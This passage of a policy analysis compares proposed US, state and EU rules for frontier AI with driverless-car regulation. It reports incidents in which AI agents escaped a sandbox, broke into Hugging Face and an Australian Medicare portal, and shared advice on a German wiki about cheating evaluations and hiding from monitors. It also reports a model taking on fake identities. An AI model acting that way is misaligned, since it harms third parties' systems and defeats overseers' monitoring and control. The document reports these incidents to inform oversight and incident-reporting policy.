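These limits all apply to customers, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved no customers. During testing, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off other people's computers, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, and another was a model that OpenAI has never named or released and has since deactivated. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then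 paused new training for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments further.

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI models hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before Reuters revealed it in September. The article also mentions a UK AI Security Institute report in which an Anthropic model took on multiple fake identities. This happened during the institute's own test, so putting the government in charge of testing does not remove the danger.

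A limit of 2,500 users, or even zero, would not have prevented any of this. The exemption cap has the same gap, because it does not apply to test cars like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg. But carmakers expose other people on purpose, because their final tests need public roads. AI companies expect their tests to stay isolated and expose the public only when that isolation fails.

A numerical limit might work better here than at release, because the company controls the number of tasks directly and no malicious user is trying to raise the rate of break-ins. If a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day with some route to the internet, and one in a million leads to a break-in, it can expect a break-in about every 100 days. At 1,000 tasks a day, it can expect one in a little under three years. These estimates are too optimistic if agents cooperate, as they seem to have done on the German website,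 because one escape may then lead to many. Even so, a limit on agents with internet access, combined with monitoring that notices a break-in within minutes, would address what happened to Hugging Face. NHTSA took much the same approach in the first stage of Zoox's 2025 demonstration.

### Approval before release

These incidents changed the debate in Congress. An earlier Senate bill had already proposed a federal reviewer for frontier AI, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after an early draft appeared (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The act would require developers to publish a report on each new model when they deploy it and to tell the government about serious risks, including those from internal use. Developers would face penalties of up to $1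 million a day for each violation. The government would license independent organisations to verify the work of the largest developers (Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)).

The same month, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Rep. Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's awkward use of an export law against Anthropic among its reasons. A kill switch resembles the power to suspend a fleet, which was the most useful part of California's permit system, but it would be useless against a model whose weights have been published.

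In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders demanding binding federal standards and independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). Two of the signatories, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, had also campaigned over the driverless car bills. In both debates they argued that companies should not set their own safety rules and that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weak federal ones.

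By early December Congress had three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
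| SAFE AI Act, draft (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce can block |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards; the government can block dangerous models |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). In September he had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They seem right about the outcome, since companies already wait for officials before some launches. A license would also give a company something to cite when it asks why it is waiting.

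MONITOR is closer to type approval for cars than to the exemption cap. An approval system needs staff and a test that people accept. It would also have to work much faster than NHTSA did with Zoox and GM. OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after the first preview of GPT-5.6, so at NHTSA's speed a model would be several generations old before it reached the public. Congress would have to set a deadline and say what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval, as in the House bill with the 90,000 cap, would allow the release of an unexamined model, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed office halt releases across the industry.

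The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in the process. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in November, outlines the bill. Government evaluators would test models before any internal or external deployment. That might have caught some of the summer's incidents, although the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties such as Hugging Face, which, like a pedestrian near a driverless car, had not agreed to the risk.

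The draft would also let CAISI hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to bounds on what goes into developing a model, which is the closest it comes to a numerical cap. The vehicle cap limits exposure, whereas these bounds would limit how dangerous the next model could become. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count than capabilities, but a company that finds a more efficient method can get a stronger model from the same chips, just as a company under the vehicle cap can drive each car more miles.

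Companies disagree with the bills' supporters about how much power the government needs. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the company's call in June for strong regulation.

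Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress. Meanwhile, the White House's task force on superintelligence has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The developers would be the auditors' clients, as Waymo was for the audit of its safety case programme.

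## State law and incident reports for frontier AI

Since 2025 members of Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the arguments are much the same as in the fight over driverless cars. Companies do not want to follow different rules in every state, and their critics ask what federal rule would replace the state ones. California and New York have passed laws that make developers of frontier AI report serious incidents, and the European Union has a similar requirement. These duties can be compared with NHTSA's crash reporting order.

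### The ten-year moratorium and its successors

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years, without putting a federal law in their place. The Senate rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Even Ted Cruz, the clause's main advocate, voted to remove it, just after the collapse of a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years.

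In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law overriding them. An executive order cannot override state law by itself; that takes Congress or an agency using power Congress gave it. Days after the order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as National Law Review noted.

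In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a narrower preemption in an early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models and respond to incidents. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

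Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, proposed a more useful test, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The 2025 moratorium fails this test because it had no protections of its own. The June draft comes much closer, since its main duties resembled California's, but it would still have overridden a separate California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

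The three-year limit also made the draft easier to defend than the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, whose restrictions on the states would have stayed in force even if NHTSA never finished its standard. But three years is a long time in AI, where developers release new models months apart.

The line between development and use could cause as much trouble as the line between a car's performance and its operation. If an agent breaks into a company's server during testing, a state rule about the break-in would probably concern development, and the state might not be able to act. If a customer's copy of the same agent later does the same thing, the rule would concern use and the state could act, although the harm to the server's owner would be the same.

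In September, Senate negotiators still wanted to override state AI laws. By early December none of the three leading proposals, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. The summer's incidents probably made it harder to argue for overriding state laws, and the Democrats' victory in the House must have contributed to the change.

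Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, though the sets may be more alike than they fear. Hochul presented New York's law as part of "a unified benchmark" with California's, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Under California's law, SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident reporting requirements at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and breaking that rule also violates California law. New York's regulator can approve federal alternatives too, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

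This arrangement is close to how the Safety Act works for cars, where a state standard has to give way only when a federal standard on the same subject exists. The arrangement covers incident reports but not the rest of SB 53. Congress could still use it as a model by writing a federal rule first and letting state rules lapse where the federal one is equivalent.

### What developers must report

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as any of four events:

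- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law's examples of such risks include help with making weapons, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. The threshold is the FRONTIER Act's: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.
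- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. NHTSA's order requires dozens of details about the vehicle, the road and the crash.

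New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul complained that the first text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

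The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and others have signed, sets the exact deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

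| | Cars: NHTSA's order | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crash with a death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment or injured pedestrian, and many lesser crashes | Four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require death, injury or huge damage | Critical safety incident, with definitions close to California's | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
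| Deadline | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Clock starts when the company | Has notice of the crash | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred | Becomes aware of the incident |
| Recipient | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities |
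| Maximum penalty | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than its length. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that New York's 72 hours begin once a developer determines that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how its staff first triage and investigate a possible incident, and analyze whether the law requires a report. A developer that took two months to determine that an incident had occurred could therefore still meet the 72-hour deadline. NHTSA closed this gap for crashes by requiring a report even when the company has not checked the facts.

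### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which set out the timeline from documents that the government gave to parliament. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had first given the date as July 18.

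OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later during a daily check of the inbox, and it took nine days to reach the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. He told the public on September 24.

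The agent had read program files and settings and created a test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

SB 53 would not have required a report because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent attacked someone else's server rather than deceiving OpenAI. Even if the breach had been reportable, the report would have gone to California, and the law does not list foreign governments among those with whom the state may share reports. New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definitions would probably have given the same result.

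The EU code is the rule most likely to have required a report. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until August 17 to report it. But a regulator could reasonably doubt that a break-in to a statistics portal with no personal data is serious. It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers agents that a company uses only internally, or attacks on countries outside the EU. Any report would have gone to European authorities, who would have had to pass it on to Canberra.

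None of these duties would clearly have led to Australia being notified. A rule modelled on the vehicle order could have, if it required developers to report whenever an agent enters another organization's computer system without permission and to notify the system's owner. With a five-day deadline from August 12, Services Australia would have heard by August 17, 24 days before the email.

Such a rule would have removed less than a third of the delay. Based on the dates in the documents, OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to send the email. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time a company takes to discover an incident. The EU code also covers detection, requiring signatories to track incidents through media reports, research and databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting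 Government Notifications* (2025). Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to impose something similar on carmakers, and the agency refused.

OpenAI seems to have handled the breach much as a security researcher would handle a bug in someone else's software, describing a "security vulnerability" and offering a briefing. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other organizations' systems, sets no strict timeline for publication. Flexible timing is reasonable when a researcher has only noticed a flaw, but less reasonable when the company's own agent has already used the flaw to break in, because the victim then needs to know quickly what the agent took and whether it can get back in.

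### What stood behind the vehicle order

NHTSA could issue its crash order in 2021 without asking Congress because the Safety Act already let it demand information from anyone. No American agency has a comparable power designed for frontier AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI did bring in researchers from two groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the break-in. But it set the terms of the review, which covered only about a week of events, whereas a carmaker cannot choose the period that NHTSA investigates.

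California's emergency office can review what developers send and must compile an annual summary, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly empower it to order developers to answer further questions. The state's attorney general can sue, and has reportedly been investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Unlike NHTSA's order, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months.

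The European Commission has the closest thing to NHTSA's power. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, get access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In October its AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had entered outside organizations' systems. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover the testing involved. If they are right, the Commission could lose its power over the cases that worry people most.

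NHTSA's triggers also work well because they require little judgment. It is easy to tell whether an airbag deployed, and the company has to report the crash whether or not the automation caused it. By contrast, SB 53's clause on deception requires a developer to decide whether its model's behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and developers have an interest in deciding that it doesn't.

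The German wiki incident is a good test of state reporting law. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a dormant programming site, where they shared advice on cheating in their evaluations and hiding their behavior from human monitors. That sounds like deception to avoid monitoring, and it happened outside any test designed to provoke it. But OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test does not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events. The Next Web found that the incident did not fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories either.

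OpenAI nevertheless sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met any deadline. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). According to the same article, the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems and leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models.

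The EU is also the strictest on penalties. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €300 million there, but no more than $1 million to California for one late report. NHTSA's daily fines add up to more than that after 36 days, so a company that has missed the deadline still has a reason to report. SB 53 requires small developers to report incidents but sets no penalty if they don't.

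Cruise paid civil and criminal penalties for crash reports that left out the dragging of a pedestrian. A similar omission would be harder to punish under SB 53, which prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made in good faith and lets a developer choose whether to update a report when it learns more. A developer that left out an equally serious fact could argue that its brief report met the law's requirements.

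Finally, NHTSA can use its recall power to act on crash reports, which is why Zoox recalled software that it did not consider defective. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law seems to let officials order a model off the market. The Commission can do so but has not yet tried, and it is unclear whether it could recall a model that the developer has never sold. For agents like the one that entered the Medicare portal, a power to halt internal use would matter more than a recall.

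### Objections to a stronger duty

AI incidents are harder to define than crashes, and a vague duty would produce either silence or a flood. Developers run billions of agent tasks, and in many of them an agent will try something it should not, such as opening a file outside its folder. Carmakers make a similar complaint about the crash order. But the difficulty is mostly with minor events. Lawmakers could draw up a short list of things that either happened or did not:

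- An agent entered another organization's system without permission.
- An agent got out of its sandbox and reached the internet.
- An agent switched off or tampered with its monitoring.
- Someone stole a model's weights.

This list would have covered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face incidents, and probably the wiki incident if the agents broke the test's rules by accessing it. It would not cover an agent that only lied to its user, just as the crash order does not cover a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus. A regulator could add other kinds of events as they came to light.

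The stronger objection is that a published report can spread a dangerous method. An account of how an agent broke into a government server might help someone do the same elsewhere, whereas a crash report does not teach anyone to crash a car. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law because the legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. EU reports also go to officials, not the public.

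This is a good reason to delay publication and leave out technical steps, but not to keep an incident secret permanently. In the Medicare case, the flaw was of little use to attackers once Australia had closed the portal and moved the data. OpenAI had no safety reason to wait 29 days before telling the one organization that could fix the flaw. A sensible rule would require prompt, confidential notice to the victim and the regulator, and a public summary once the victim has repaired the flaw.

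A heavier penalty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old runs, which no law seems to have required. If every finding brought a fine for lateness, the next company might prefer not to search. Counting the reporting deadline from discovery reduces this problem, but it also benefits developers that monitor badly. Carmakers that collect little crash data benefit from the same weakness in NHTSA's order. The EU's duty to track incidents partly addresses this. A regulator could also set lower fines for breaches that a company finds and reports itself, and higher fines for those that outsiders find first.

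Voluntary reporting has so far given the public more information about misbehaving agents than any law has. On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on its models' unexpected or concerning behavior, and by mid-October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune. But OpenAI chooses what to include, and its promise to report came only after Reuters had revealed the wiki incident.

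California must publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports in 2027. If it lists few or no incidents for a year in which OpenAI alone published 19, the state's reporting triggers are too narrow. Many incidents that the public had not heard of would mean that voluntary disclosure has been leaving out a lot, and would make the case for a federal reporting duty much stronger. But because there are only a handful of large developers, the state may struggle to describe an incident in detail without revealing whose model was involved.
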